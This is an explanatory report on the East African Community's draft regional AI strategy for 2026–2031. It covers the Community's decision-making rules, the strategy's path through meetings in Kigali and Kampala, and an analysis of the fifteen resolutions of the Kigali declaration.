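# The East African Community's draft artificial intelligence strategy

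## What is the East African Community, and who decides in it?

The East African Community (EAC) is a regional organisation of eight states with its headquarters in Arusha, Tanzania. Its members, which it calls Partner States, are Burundi, the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DR Congo), Kenya, Rwanda, Somalia, South Sudan, Tanzania and Uganda. The EAC is drafting a common artificial intelligence (AI) plan, the EAC Artificial Intelligence Strategy (2026–2031). The draft was before ministers in November 2026, as Whitehead reported in *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* (2026). How much effect the strategy could have depends largely on the EAC's general rules about who may decide what, and which decisions Partner States must obey.

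Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda ran an earlier Community, which collapsed in 1977. In the preamble to the East African Community's *The Treaty, 1999* (1999), the three governments attributed the collapse partly to a lack of political will and unequal sharing of the benefits. The new Treaty entered into force in July 2000. Burundi and Rwanda joined in 2007, South Sudan in 2016, DR Congo in 2022 and Somalia in 2024.

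The East African Community is populous and poor. Its *Overview of EAC* lists 302.2 million people and a combined gross domestic product (GDP) of $312.9 billion. Elsewhere, its website gives a newer population estimate of 331 million with the same GDP figure, so the GDP figure is probably old. With either population, GDP is roughly $1,000 per person a year. In *Statement by His Excellency Hon. William Samoei Ruto*, Kenya's president put trade among the Partner States at $40.3 billion in 2025, up from $33 billion in 2024. That total adds exports to imports, so it may well count many shipments twice.

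The EAC's main purpose is trade. Article 5 of the Treaty sets four stages of integration: a customs union, a common market, a monetary union and finally a political federation. In a customs union, members drop tariffs on each other's goods and charge the same tariff on goods from outside (Article 75). A common market also lets workers, services, capital and businesses move freely (Article 76). The EAC has had a common market since 2010, at least formally. The monetary union and political federation are still goals.

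The Community's 1999 treaty contains nothing on AI. The closest provision is Article 103, in which the Partner States commit to co-operating in science, including the "promotion, development and application of information technology" and common ethical guidelines for research. Article 7 also lists information and technology among the things that should move freely between them.

### How a policy reaches the top

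A regional policy usually begins with experts and officials. The Treaty provides for Sectoral Committees, which each draw up a programme for their own field. They report to a Co-ordination Committee of permanent secretaries, the senior civil servants of the national ministries (Articles 17 to 21). The Co-ordination Committee passes reports and recommendations to ministers.

The first ministers to see a text are normally those responsible for its field, who meet as a Sectoral Council. There is one for education and science and another for trade. The trade ministers' Sectoral Council began its 49th meeting in November 2026 and held it at three levels, as Said reported in *EAC Ministers use the 49th SCTIFI meeting to advance regional trade* (2026). Senior officials, permanent secretaries and ministers all attend these meetings, according to allAfrica's *EAC Ministers Set Long-Term Agenda to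 Deepen Regional Integration*. The officials have usually settled most of the wording before the ministers meet.

The Council of Ministers, the EAC's main policy-making organ, is above the Sectoral Councils. Each Partner State sends its minister for EAC affairs, its attorney general and any other ministers it chooses (Article 13). The Council meets twice a year, once just before the Summit, the meeting of the heads of state and the EAC's highest organ. The Summit gives "general directions and impetus" (Article 11) and considers whatever the Council submits to it.

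Under Article 14(3)(i), a Sectoral Council's decisions count as decisions of the Council itself if they fall within the work the Council assigned to it. A text can therefore become EAC policy at the Sectoral Council, one step earlier than the usual sequence suggests. In November 2026 a Joint Sectoral Council of defence, security and foreign policy ministers adopted a regional plan for El Niño floods and told the Secretariat to prepare its implementation by the end of the month. Xinhua's *EAC adopts regional El Nino emergency response plan* (2026) reasonably treated this as adoption by the EAC. A Sectoral Council also reviewed the draft of the Seventh EAC Development Strategy, but the finished strategy went on to the Summit, which launched it in March 2026, as the East African Community later reported. Politics and custom seem to determine which body a strategy reaches last more than law does.

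The other rule is consensus. If the leader of any delegation to the Council records an objection to a proposal, the Council cannot proceed and must refer it to the Summit, unless the leader withdraws the objection (Article 15). The Summit also decides by consensus (Article 12). Any one of the eight governments can therefore hold up almost any proposal, which gives drafters a strong reason to write texts that no government will oppose.

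### The Secretariat, the specialised institutions, the parliament and the court

The Secretariat in Arusha is the EAC's civil service. It prepares agendas and studies, submits recommendations to the Council, seeks funding and carries out what the Council and Summit decide (Article 71). The Secretary General heads it for a single five-year term. Stephen Mbundi held the post in August 2026 (Takwa, *EAC, EABC strengthen trade partnership*, 2026).

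Two specialised institutions matter for AI. The East African Science and Technology Commission (EASTECO), in Kigali, leads the work on the AI strategy. The Inter-University Council for East Africa (IUCEA), in Kampala, works on higher education, including common curricula. It predates the present EAC, having survived the collapse of the first one in 1977, and Article 102 commits the Partner States to reviving it. The Council can give orders to both institutions. They can draft documents, convene meetings and advise, but they are not among the organs listed in Article 9 and cannot give orders to a government.

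The East African Legislative Assembly, the regional parliament, passes the Community's laws. The national parliaments of the eight member states each elect nine people who are not their own members, for a total of 72. These elected members decide by majority vote (Article 58), unlike the ministers. The ministers for EAC affairs also sit in the Assembly but cannot vote.

The East African Court of Justice interprets the Treaty. A Partner State can bring a case against another Partner State (Article 28), and the Secretary General can bring one after a slower procedure through the Council (Article 29). More unusually, any person resident in a Partner State can ask the Court to rule on whether a government's action is lawful. They must file within two months of the action or of learning about it (Article 30). A state must carry out a judgment "without delay" (Article 38).

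### What binds a Partner State

The EAC produces several kinds of text, and they differ a great deal in force.

| Instrument | How it comes about | Effect on a Partner State |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | The Council recommends it, the Summit approves it, and the states sign and ratify it (Article 151) | Becomes part of the Treaty and binds the states that ratify it |
| Act of the Community | The Assembly passes a Bill and the heads of state assent (Articles 62 and 63) | Has the force of law in each state and takes precedence over similar national law (Article 8) |
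| Council regulation or directive | The Council agrees on it by consensus and publishes it in the EAC's Gazette (Articles 14 and 15) | Binding (Article 16) |
| Council decision | The Council, or a Sectoral Council in its place, agrees on it by consensus | Binding (Article 16) |
| Council recommendation or opinion | The Council issues it (Article 14) | Absent from the list of binding texts in Article 16 |
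| Strategy or declaration | Ministers or heads of state approve it | None of its own; a decision or directive may give it some |

EAC laws, regulations and directives need national legislation to have force in a member state, and Article 8 requires each state to pass it. Tanzania's Parliament did so with the *Treaty for the Establishment of the East African Community Act*. Once this legislation is in place, regional rules can apply directly to private firms. In 2026, for example, the East African Community's Competition Authority opened an inquiry under 2025 regulations into a merger between Vodafone Kenya and Safaricom, the Kenyan telecoms company.

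The Council's decision to adopt a strategy is binding, so "a strategy is not binding", in the bottom row of the table, is slightly too simple. What the decision obliges anyone to do depends on its verbs. At its 39th meeting the Council approved strategies for the cotton and leather industries and directed Partner States to give priority to carrying them out. It also directed them to "encourage" public bodies to buy uniforms and bedding from the region's textile makers, according to the East African Community's *39th meeting of the council of ministers approves crucial cotton, textile*. A direction on an AI module for undergraduates was softer still. Ministers approved the module and directed states to consider adding it to degree programmes, according to The Observer's *EAC ministers approve AI module for university students* (2026). A government could therefore comply by considering the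 module, even if it then turned it down.

The same is true of declarations, including the one on AI that EAC ministers issued in April 2026. A declaration records a common position that officials can cite to each other for years, which has some value, but it gives the Court very little to enforce.

A strategy can set targets, divide up work and give donors and ministries a shared list of work to fund, but its targets may not be met. The EAC's industrialisation strategy for 2012–2032 aims to raise manufactured goods to 60% of merchandise exports and local value added from 8.6% to 40%. Andrew Mold, who directs the UN Economic Commission for Africa's office in Eastern Africa, told a meeting in Kigali that the region was off track, with manufacturing "stagnating or declining" as a share of output. The meeting ended with a call for the Council to adopt stronger enforcement, according to the UN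 Economic Commission for Africa's *East African community dialogue calls for stronger regional action to boost industrialisation* (2026).

### A law and a strategy compared: the case of trade barriers

The East African Community (2017) has an Act against non-tariff barriers. These are rules and practices, other than customs duties, that hinder trade, such as needless repeat testing of goods or a road charge that burdens foreign lorries more than local ones. Section 5 forbids Partner States from imposing such barriers, and section 6 forbids their officials from causing traders extra cost or delay without legal authority. Section 19 gives the Act precedence over national law.

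Suppose a Ugandan exporter's goods are held at the Kenyan border for tests they have already passed. The exporter can complain to a national monitoring committee, and the two governments must then talk. If they fail to agree, Uganda notifies the Secretary General. If Uganda doesn't do so within 30 days, the exporter can. The case can then go to the Council, which may issue a directive, and anyone wronged by the outcome can go to the Court. If an official broke section 6 of the Act, the state owes the exporter compensation. The Act creates duties that traders can invoke, but it creates no crimes, so customs officers don't risk prison under it.

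Changing an Act takes time. On 30 November 2026, at its 48th Ordinary Meeting, the Council adopted an amendment Bill on how states identify, report and remove trade barriers, as Akankwatsa reported in *EAC ministers move to strengthen law against cross-border trade barriers* (2026). The Council's approval only sends the Bill to the Assembly, which has yet to debate it, and InAfrika's *EAC ministers back trade-barrier bill for regional assembly* (2026) found no date for its enactment. An Assembly committee may also hold public hearings on a Bill, as one did across the Partner States in 2026 for a seed Bill, according to the East African Community. Once the Assembly passes a Bill, it goes to the heads of state for assent. If they do not assent within three months, the Bill returns to the Assembly, and it lapses if any of them withholds assent the second time (Article 63).

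Ministers can approve a strategy in an afternoon, without a parliamentary vote or a head of state's signature, but it creates no offences or rights. If a government ignored its part in the AI strategy, a resident could in theory still bring a case under Article 30. The resident would have to show that the government had acted unlawfully or infringed the Treaty, and missing a target in a plan is unlikely to count as either.

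Passing an Act does not guarantee that member states will comply. In October 2026 Uganda and Kenya were still negotiating over barriers to each other's goods, although the Common Market Protocol and the 2017 Act both forbid such barriers, according to allAfrica's *Uganda, Kenya Agree to Scrap Barriers Choking Cross-Border Trade* (2026). In June a senior Kenyan official had to ask Kenya's own parliament to bring its tax law into line with EAC rules, according to allAfrica's *EAC Ministry Urges Tax Alignment to Prevent Trade Disputes* (2026).

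The Council can recommend that the Summit sanction a member state that breaks the rules. TMEA, a trade body that supported the drafting of the 2017 Act, saw great value in this power (*EAC Elimination of NTB Act*). But the Summit decides by consensus, and the Treaty disregards the accused state's view only when the penalty is suspension or expulsion (Article 148), so that state appears able to veto any milder sanction.

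### An AI strategy and an AI law

An AI strategy is a plan in which one or more governments set out what they want from AI over a period of years and who should do what to achieve it. It typically covers training, research, computing equipment and data, and may promise new rules. An AI law sets the rules for what companies and public bodies must or must not do with AI, and names an authority or court that can act when they disobey.

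A strategy might call for Partner States to develop safeguards for automated decisions, such as a bank using software to decide who gets a loan. But a rejected customer could do nothing with that strategy until a law entitled them to an explanation and specified who would fine the bank for refusing one.

In the EAC, any of the eight national parliaments could legislate, or the region could do so through a protocol, a Council regulation or an Act. The AI strategy might prompt work on one of these, but that work could also start without it. Article 59 allows any member of the Assembly to introduce a Bill on a matter within the EAC's powers, as long as the Bill does not draw on the EAC's funds.

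## How did the strategy reach ministers, and has it been adopted?

EAC ministers responsible for education and science adopted the strategy in Kampala at the end of October 2026, according to The Observer. It is unclear whether any other body still has to approve it. In mid-November, Whitehead still described the text as a draft before ministers. The Council of Ministers met at the end of that month, but its known decisions concern other subjects.

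### From a science policy to a draft

AI entered the EAC's plans through its science, technology and innovation policy for 2023–2033. The policy names AI as a main area of focus, along with digital technologies, big data, biotechnology and space science, as Sibomana, Mukanyiligira and colleagues reported in *Artificial Intelligence for a Resilient, Inclusive and Innovative East Africa* (2026), the proceedings of a conference in Kigali. They described the policy as "recently adopted" in 2026, so it may have been approved well after 2023. Such delays seem common. The EAC launched its space science strategy for 2023–2028 at the same conference, about halfway through that period.

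Outside bodies were meanwhile asking for something more specific on AI. In 2024 a forum of UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, produced the Nairobi Statement, which called for better co-ordination within East Africa in carrying out the African Union's AI strategy. A review the following year by the Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law at Strathmore University in Nairobi, *AI Governance Landscape in the East African Region*, found national policies at very different stages and no overarching regional framework. The EAC's own work on AI was piecemeal at that point. In January 2025, for example, it publicised a call for customs authorities to use AI to simplify their procedures.

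The centre's researchers worried that an AI service operating across borders would face different levels of oversight in different countries. They wanted regional arrangements for standardising the main elements of oversight and training regulators jointly.

The strategy existed in draft by March 2026. EASTECO, the EAC's science and technology commission, had the mandate to develop it and worked with the Secretariat in Arusha. GIZ, Germany's development agency, supported the process.

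### The Kigali conference, 30 March to 1 April 2026

EASTECO and IUCEA, the EAC's higher education body, hold a regional science conference roughly every two years. The fourth, in Kigali, was the first to focus entirely on AI. It drew 475 registered delegates from 18 countries, and another 977 registered to follow it online. On the opening day the organisers launched the EAC AI Alliance, a platform meant to bring governments, universities, firms and donors together on AI.

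The draft strategy came up the next day at the first East African Digital Leaders Forum on Artificial Intelligence, a meeting of senior digital policymakers from the Partner States, regional institutions and development partners. According to EAC Germany's *East African Community Takes a Defining Step Toward a Regional AI Network* (2026), the organisers wanted the forum to refine the draft, introduce a structure for governing digital transformation, and bring the states closer together on policy, infrastructure and investment.

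The organisers propose that the Digital Leaders Forum continue as a permanent governing structure linking national platforms to a regional one. Participants asked who would sit on it, how universities and research institutes would be represented, and how it would avoid duplicating the African Union's AI Council. They also asked for places for young people and women. The meeting left these points open and recommended that the organisers define the membership and roles of both the Forum and the Alliance.

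Sibomana and colleagues recorded strong support from the Partner States for the draft strategy, which is built on seven "strategic pillars", or areas of work. They also recorded some substantial criticism from participants, who asked for solid baseline data, measurable indicators, and clearer plans for carrying out and funding the strategy. These are serious gaps in a five-year plan. If a strategy promises more AI graduates, for instance, nobody can judge in 2031 whether it has succeeded without knowing how many there were in 2026.

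There was also a "strong call to move beyond validation toward active co-creation". Validation, in which experts and other stakeholders agree that a draft is ready for ministers, has no legal force and usually comes after most of the writing is done. The participants apparently wanted to help write the text before being asked to endorse it. Several countries proposed their own priorities, including AI models for local languages, data management and infrastructure, and the meeting asked DR Congo to send further contributions in writing.

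That request may reflect a wider imbalance in who took part. Rwanda, the host, supplied a third of the in-person delegates. Online, 35% of registrations came from Rwanda, 22% from Kenya and 20% from Uganda, while DR Congo, Somalia and South Sudan each accounted for less than 2%. These figures cover the whole conference, so they are only a rough guide to who shaped the draft.

The forum recommended that the organisers finalise and validate the strategy on a defined timeline, then submit it to "relevant regional bodies". The rapporteurs saw this as a step towards formal adoption "at the highest policy levels". Both phrases suggest the organisers had more than one meeting of ministers in mind.

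On 1 April, the last day, ministers issued the Kigali declaration on AI. Accounts differ slightly on which ministers were involved. Sibomana and colleagues list the ministers for information and communication technology (ICT), for science and for EAC affairs, and write that they "endorsed" the text. Benamara (2026), in *East African Community Unveils Regional Framework to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence Development*, adds the education ministers and writes that the ministers "adopted" it. Some governments may have sent officials, since the proceedings refer to "ministers and/or their representatives", but Kampala Post's *EAC Countries Agree to Create Regional AI Fund, Push for Digital Sovereignty* presents the commitments as pledges by all eight Partner States.

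One of the declaration's fifteen resolutions was to launch a regional Digital Leaders Forum, as Daniel (2026) reported in *East Africa agrees on 15 resolutions to advance AI*, although the Forum had first met a day earlier. The declaration apparently also treated the strategy as the region's guiding framework for AI, when it was still a draft. The Partner States had just asked the organisers to improve it, and experts would not validate it until the following month. Citing the draft could signal that ministers wanted a strategy, but it could hardly count as approval of wording that could still change.

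The conference did not claim final authority either. Sibomana and colleagues wrote that the differences between the countries were a strong argument for taking some resolutions to higher bodies through the EAC's existing protocols and committees.

### Validation in Kampala, May 2026

The two-day validation workshop opened on a Monday in May 2026 at Hotel Africana in Kampala. The Secretariat and EASTECO convened it, and GIZ supported it through its programme for the EAC AI Alliance. Fortunate Muyambi, EASTECO's deputy executive secretary, told Okitela that experts from all eight Partner States had come to validate the strategy and agree on what it should include (*EAC regional validation meeting discusses AI strategy implementation*).

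At most eight weeks had passed since the Digital Leaders Forum, a short time to collect baseline data from eight countries, devise indicators and work out how to finance a regional plan. The organisers seem to have known that some of this was unfinished. They wrote in their concept note that the workshop should also produce commitments on priorities and financing, and a roadmap with responsibilities, timelines and an indication of the resources needed. The March participants had asked for much the same.

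The experts validated the text. ITWeb's *East Africa validates regional AI strategy* mentions no figures, budget or roadmap, so it is unclear whether the March criticisms led to changes. In the article, Muyambi described the process as a shift from technical drafting to collective regional ownership. That is a generous description of a two-day meeting of experts, though all eight states took part.

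According to the concept note, the workshop was to deliver a strategy ready for "the relevant Sectoral Council for formal adoption". The note did not mention the full Council of Ministers or the Summit. The organisers designed the strategy to complement the draft EAC Digital Transformation Strategy for 2026–2030, and the two went to ministers together.

### The October adoption and the November "draft"

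The 21st Sectoral Council on Education, Science and Technology, Culture and Sports met from 27 to 31 October 2026 at IUCEA's headquarters in Kampala. Phyllis Chemutai, Uganda's minister of state for primary education, chaired the ministers' session. On 2 November, The Observer published a story from the news agency URN reporting that the ministers had adopted the AI strategy, the digital transformation strategy and a biotechnology strategy.

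The ministers met ten months into the strategy's first year and had much other business. They approved a regional network of universities for AI, a qualifications framework for vocational training and an AI module for undergraduates. They also endorsed three documents on AI in teacher education and discussed what universities charge students from other Partner States. With so much to cover, they probably accepted most of the wording as their officials had settled it.

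The report is credible because it gives the meeting, the dates and the chair, and the result matches the plan in the May concept note. It also fits what other EAC ministers did that month, when those for tourism and wildlife adopted a ten-year marketing strategy for their field. The headline of Daily News' *EAC adopts 10-year tourism marketing strategy* (2026) credited that decision to the whole Community, which can be legally correct under Article 14 of the Treaty.

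On 17 November, however, Whitehead wrote on the news site iAfrica that the Partner States were "working towards" a common approach, with a draft strategy before ministers. The very short item does not identify the ministers or the meeting. The two reports could both be accurate.

The education and science ministers may have adopted the text and sent it to the full Council of Ministers. This would fit the timing, since officials began preparing the Council's next meeting six days after Whitehead's item appeared. There is also a precedent, since the cotton and leather strategies went to the full Council. A text can be "adopted" before the process is over, as with the trade-barriers Bill, which the Council "adopted" but which is not yet law.

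Alternatively, the ICT ministers may still have had to consider the strategy. They had endorsed the Kigali declaration, and AI policy depends on data centres, networks and data rules, which education ministries seldom control. The Council might not have assigned all of these to its education and science ministers. In that case, their October decision would settle only part of the strategy, and the same doubt would apply even more strongly to the digital transformation strategy.

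Whitehead may also have relied on older information, or used "draft" loosely for a text with no published final version. The EAC itself has used the word loosely, announcing that the Council had approved the "Final Draft" of the leather strategy.

Of these explanations, referral to the full Council seems the most likely, mainly because of the dates. The rapporteurs in Kigali had also expected the strategy to go to the highest policy levels. However, the concept note set out a plan for adoption by a Sectoral Council and described no later step, which counts against this explanation. The minutes of the October meeting would probably show whether ministers adopted the strategy outright or recommended it to the Council.

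### The 48th Council of Ministers

The Council met in August 2026, before the education and science ministers had considered the strategy. The East African Community says that meeting dealt with recruitment to its institutions. The Council's first real opportunity to consider the strategy was its 48th Ordinary Meeting, which opened in Kampala on 23 November.

Senior officials met first, with permanent secretaries due to follow on 27 and 28 November and ministers on 1 December, according to Channel Africa's *EAC officials meet in Uganda to boost regional trade*. The ministers seem to have met slightly earlier than planned, because their reported decisions date from 30 November. The agenda included "digital growth", which could include the AI strategy but doesn't show that ministers discussed it. allAfrica's *Somalia Participates in 48th Ordinary Meeting of EAC Council of Ministers* (2026)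 lists the agenda items as past decisions, financial and administrative matters, and priorities for integration.

Besides the trade-barriers Bill, the Council approved a framework for co-ordinating social security when workers move between Partner States, InAfrika reported. Neither InAfrika nor Akankwatsa mentions AI, but both were writing about trade, so the omission is weak evidence that the Council did not act on the strategy. InAfrika also links to an account by Uganda's ministry for EAC affairs that presents the decisions as a broad package on trade, mobility and digital matters, which could include the AI strategy. It is unconfirmed whether the Council adopted the strategy, took note of the October decision or did not address the matter.

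The heads of state have probably not dealt with the draft strategy. They held their 25th ordinary Summit in Arusha on 7 March 2026, three weeks before the Kigali conference, and there is no report of a later Summit. In Arusha they made Rebecca Kadaga, Uganda's minister for EAC affairs, chair of the Council, as Samuel (2026) reported in *Rt. Hon. Rebecca Kadaga*.

If the education and science ministers had the authority to adopt the strategy, their decision already has the force of a Council decision, and the Secretariat and EASTECO can start work on it. If the Council still has to approve it, any one government can object and send the strategy to the Summit, which could delay it by months. Officials might also reopen the wording before then, so it is still safer to call the strategy a draft.

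If finally adopted, the strategy would join thousands of Council decisions, many of which have not been fully carried out. Before the November meeting, officials counted 3,697 decisions and directives from the Council's first 47 meetings, Channel Africa reported. Partner States and EAC bodies had fully carried out 2,587 of them, or 70%, and had not started on 272. The remaining 838, nearly a quarter, were presumably partly carried out. An instruction to hold a workshop counts the same as an instruction to change national law, so the 70% figure probably overstates progress on difficult decisions. The strategy would be one of the difficult ones, because it runs for five years and needs money and new rules from eight governments.

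## What do the strategy and the Kigali declaration ask of the states?

The strategy and the Kigali declaration call on the Partner States to bring their AI policies closer together, share data and computing, and train more people. The two-page declaration is public, and none of its fifteen resolutions contains a deadline, a sum of money or a target. EASTECO does not seem to have published the strategy, so readers have to rely on accounts by the organisations that commissioned, supported or commented on it.

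### What is known of the strategy

The strategy's subtitle, "Ethical, Inclusive, and Sustainable AI for Regional Development", appears in the references of the *East African Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Outlook Report*, a review of AI policy in Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda. The report is by CIPIT, the Strathmore University centre that had found no regional framework a year earlier. The reference leads only to the front page of EASTECO's conference site. CIPIT based its description of the regional approach on a concept note for the Kigali conference, so its researchers may not have had the strategy itself.

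Consultants probably wrote the first draft. In the East African Community's *Request for Expression of Interest* (2025), EASTECO invited individual consultants from the region to bid for the work by 28 August 2025. It would choose the best proposal within a fixed budget. The Partner States discussed a draft seven months later. It had seven pillars, but their names are not public. The priorities that countries raised in that discussion may be among the pillars, or may be what the countries thought the draft lacked.

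The fullest public account of the strategy is EAC Germany's *EAC in the Global AI Discourse* (2026), which appeared on 5 May, around the time of the validation workshop. EAC Germany publishes news of Germany's development work with the EAC, including GIZ's, so it has an interest in presenting the strategy well. According to this account, the strategy supports common policies, cross-border data flows, joint research, and investment in shared infrastructure and skills. The main argument is that eight governments working separately would pay several times for the same things.

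Under these measures, a government would have less freedom to write its own rules because it would align its policy with its neighbours'. It might have to pay towards a data centre in another country, and it would have to let hospitals, banks or ministries send records to places where another state's police and courts have authority. The public accounts describe the savings in much more detail than these drawbacks.

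EAC Germany gives several examples of the benefits. A young tea farmer in Kericho, in western Kenya, gets local weather forecasts and advice on using inputs. During a disease outbreak, clinicians use data tools to diagnose patients and plan resources. A master's student at a science university in Arusha gets more personalised teaching, and entrepreneurs find customers in other countries.

A regional strategy matters much more to some of these people than to others. Kenya could arrange the farmer's forecasts by itself, with its own weather data and a company or ministry to run the service. Outbreaks cross borders, so doctors in western Uganda would benefit from eastern DR Congo's case data. Entrepreneurs probably have the most to gain, because a firm selling software in all eight countries may otherwise face eight sets of rules.

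Sources differ slightly on the priority sectors. CIPIT lists public administration, healthcare and agriculture. The Observer adds education and industry, but its list also covers the digital transformation and biotechnology strategies. The Digital Leaders Forum, the March meeting of senior digital policymakers, recommended starting with a few flagship projects in sectors such as agriculture, health and trade.

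According to CIPIT, the regional approach also aims to help members with less capacity benefit from AI and to let the EAC take a common position when international bodies write rules. Help for those members could mean money, scholarships or access to a shared computer, which would have very different costs. No public account specifies which of these the strategy includes.

Governments are asked to match what schools and universities teach to what employers need. EAC Germany calls the future of work the region's most pressing structural challenge and writes that up to half of jobs may require digital skills by 2030. It gives no source for this figure, and "digital skills" could mean anything from using a payment app to writing software.

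ITWeb reported that a regional platform would let member states review how AI is deployed, but did not identify the body that would run the reviews or the procedure it would follow. The platform could amount to little more than a regular meeting, or it could be one of the strongest parts of the strategy if governments were to examine each other's use of AI and publish what they find.

Public accounts of the plan contain almost no figures beyond its dates and the number of pillars. There is no public sign of the roadmap that the organisers wanted from the validation workshop. EAC Germany wrote that the next phase would focus on "mobilising investment", which suggests that most of the money was not yet in place.

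### The fifteen resolutions

The declaration is much easier to find. Sibomana and colleagues print it in full in the Kigali proceedings, and the East African Business Council (EABC) links to it in a news item, *4th EAC Regional Science, Technology and Innovation (STI) Conference, Kigali, Rwanda* (2026). The table groups the resolutions by their main aim, although several could go in more than one row.

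| Aim | What the ministers resolved to do (number of the resolution) | Body with a stated role |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alignment | Support national AI policies that match the regional strategy (1); set up a Digital Leaders Forum (8); write AI into development plans as an industrial priority (10); form regional and global partnerships (15) | Digital Leaders Forum, to harmonise national efforts |
| Skills | Harmonise curricula, certificates and accreditation (5); keep AI talent and support local innovation (12) | None |
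| Infrastructure | Invest in shared compute, data centres, cloud systems, hubs and networks (6) | None in resolution 6; resolution 3 gives a Centre of Excellence a co-ordinating role |
| Data and AI sovereignty | Harmonise data governance (7); support local datasets, African-language models and local cloud infrastructure (9) | None |
| Money | Set up a Regional AI Technologies Fund (4) | The fund, with no manager |
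| Ethics | Promote responsible AI through risk-based regulation (11) | None |
| Research | Support the EAC AI Alliance (2); establish and strengthen a Centre of Excellence (3); reform research and open science (13); link universities with industry (14) | EAC AI Alliance and the Centre of Excellence |

The ministers speak collectively throughout. Five of the resolutions start with "establish", but none assigns the work to a particular government, ministry or EAC institution. Others start with "support", "promote" or "strengthen". A government could meet these with a conference or a press release, so failure would be hard to prove.

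Another weakness is that only the ministers for science, ICT, education and EAC affairs signed the declaration. Finance ministers did not sign, although the text commits governments to a new fund, large shared investments and changes to public procurement. Industry ministers did not sign either, although one resolution makes AI an industrial priority. The ministers who signed still have to persuade these colleagues to support the text.

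#### Policy alignment

The declaration's most direct request to governments, in Resolution 1, is to have a national AI policy in line with the regional strategy. Alignment is hard to judge while the strategy is unpublished, because a company or a member of a national parliament cannot compare the two texts. Kenya and Rwanda adopted their national documents before the regional strategy existed, and the declaration does not specify whether they would need to revise them. The declaration could easily have included a checkable commitment, such as one that all eight states will have adopted a policy by 2028.

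The BizLens' *East Africa banks on AI to facilitate industrial transformation* presents the declaration as a formal shift from treating AI as part of a digital agenda to treating it as industrial policy. A digital agenda usually covers areas such as internet access and online public services. Under an industrial policy, a government tries to build up particular industries, perhaps through cheap loans, tax breaks or its own purchases. That would be a substantial change, but the resolution's instruction is to integrate AI into national and regional development plans, and a plan can include AI without a budget for it. According to CIPIT, Uganda's current national plan already identifies AI and cloud computing as useful infrastructure, so Uganda could claim to have done part of this before the ministers met.

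#### Skills

The resolution on common curricula and certificates (5) is one of the more practical ones. An employer in Dar es Salaam may not know how much to trust an AI certificate from a college in Bujumbura. If both countries taught to the same standard and accepted each other's accreditation, the employer could rely on the certificate and the graduate could look for work in a much larger market. Kampala Post reported that ministers also agreed to strengthen technical and vocational training, so the plan extends beyond universities.

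Skills are also the area with the clearest progress since April. At their October meeting, the education and science ministers told IUCEA to develop a framework for introducing the AI module for undergraduates, according to The Observer. They also asked for certification benchmarks for AI in Kiswahili, though The Observer does not say who would write them. For teacher training, they endorsed three documents, which cover curriculum and competencies, institutional policy, and codes of conduct. The declaration had not named an institution to work on the module. IUCEA now has that role, but there is still no published date or target for the number of students.

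The resolution on keeping talent and supporting "homegrown" innovation (12) is harder to interpret in a common market. If a Burundian engineer moves to Nairobi, Burundi loses talent but the region does not. If a Kenyan ministry changes its procurement rules to favour Kenyan software over a better Ugandan product, it supports local innovation but makes regional trade harder. The declaration does not specify whether "local" means national or East African, and governments under pressure from their own firms will probably choose the national meaning. In October, by contrast, the ministers called for faster work on mutual recognition so that engineers, accountants and other professionals can practise across borders.

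#### Infrastructure, data and ownership

Resolution 6, on shared infrastructure, looks the most expensive. The ministers want joint investment in compute, data centres and cloud systems so that each state doesn't have to build its own. The Digital Leaders Forum preferred a hybrid model, with some national and some regional equipment. Governments would accept that more easily than a single regional site, but the region saves less as states build more at home. The declaration sets no target for computing power and no rule for choosing where it goes.

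Shared equipment is of limited use if data cannot reach it, hence the call for harmonised data governance (7). For example, researchers who want to train a program to recognise a crop disease using photographs from farms in three countries would need to know whether they may combine the photographs, who may see the farmers' details, and which country's authority would deal with a complaint. The ministers agreed that common rules are needed but left their content to be decided later.

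Resolution 9 covers AI sovereignty, which broadly means the region's control over the data, models and computing that its AI systems depend on. The ministers resolved to support local datasets, models for African languages, local cloud infrastructure, and designs that ensure "African ownership of data and AI systems". "Ensure" is one of the strongest words in the declaration, but it doesn't specify who the owner would be. A government, a Kenyan bank, a university and the farmers who took the pictures could all claim to be the African owners of the same set of photographs, and have different ideas about how to use it.

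Ownership also conflicts somewhat with open science, which resolution 13 promotes. If Rwandan researchers publish a large set of recordings in Kinyarwanda, anyone can download it, including foreign companies that may use it to build products and sell them back to Rwanda. In Kigali, a speaker from the African Union Commission argued that openness strengthens Africa's control over its knowledge. This could be true if publication helps African researchers more than it helps their larger competitors, which depends on the licence and on who has the computing power to use the data. The declaration supports both aims but has no rule for cases where they conflict.

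#### Money and research

The fund in resolution 4 is supposed to help AI research and products grow through "blended finance", which usually means that governments or donors take on some of the risk, for example by accepting the first losses, so that private investors will join. The ministers also want "bankable" projects, meaning projects likely enough to repay their cost that a bank or investor would fund them. Nkurunziza's press article *The EAC Multi-Million AI Fund* reported that the states had "launched" the fund, but the declaration only commits the ministers to establishing one, without an amount, a contributor or an opening date.

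On a much smaller scale, EASTECO and its partners gave $160,000 in Kigali to 16 enterprises led by women and young people, or $10,000 each, Kampala Post reported. The rapporteurs' table of the pitches lists a possible use of AI for only two of the 16, a solar power business and a firm that recycles plastic. The scheme was for entrepreneurs generally, so the awards don't show that a fund for AI was already working.

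The declaration has more resolutions on research than on funding. Two of the research resolutions rely on bodies that the declaration would support or create. The others would change how universities judge research, give more room to indigenous knowledge, and make collaboration with industry more regular. Governments could measure progress on several of these, for example by tracking research spending as a share of GDP or the number of joint projects, but the declaration includes none of these measures. At the forum in March, the organisers heard participants criticise the draft strategy for lacking indicators. Ministers issued the declaration the next day, and it lacks them too.

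### Risk-based regulation and the harms it should prevent

Resolution 11, the only one mainly about safeguards, calls for "risk-based regulatory frameworks", transparency, accountability and alignment with international standards. Risk-based regulation sets stricter requirements for AI systems that could do more harm.

A risk-based law would leave a hospital's appointment-booking program mostly alone, because patients would just wait longer if it failed. But if a program that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis fails, a sick person may go untreated. The law might therefore require the program's maker to test it on patients like those it will serve before the hospital can use it, and to report serious errors afterwards. The law might also require that a doctor can overrule the result.

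This approach suits governments that want safeguards without burdening every small firm. At a Kigali session on AI and climate, participants warned that too much regulation could hinder innovation. But someone has to decide which uses are risky. If Rwanda treated the X-ray program as high-risk and Tanzania did not, the program's maker would face two procedures and Tanzanian patients would have less protection. Because the resolution refers to "frameworks" in the plural and contains no common list of risky uses, all eight governments could follow it and still end up with incompatible rules.

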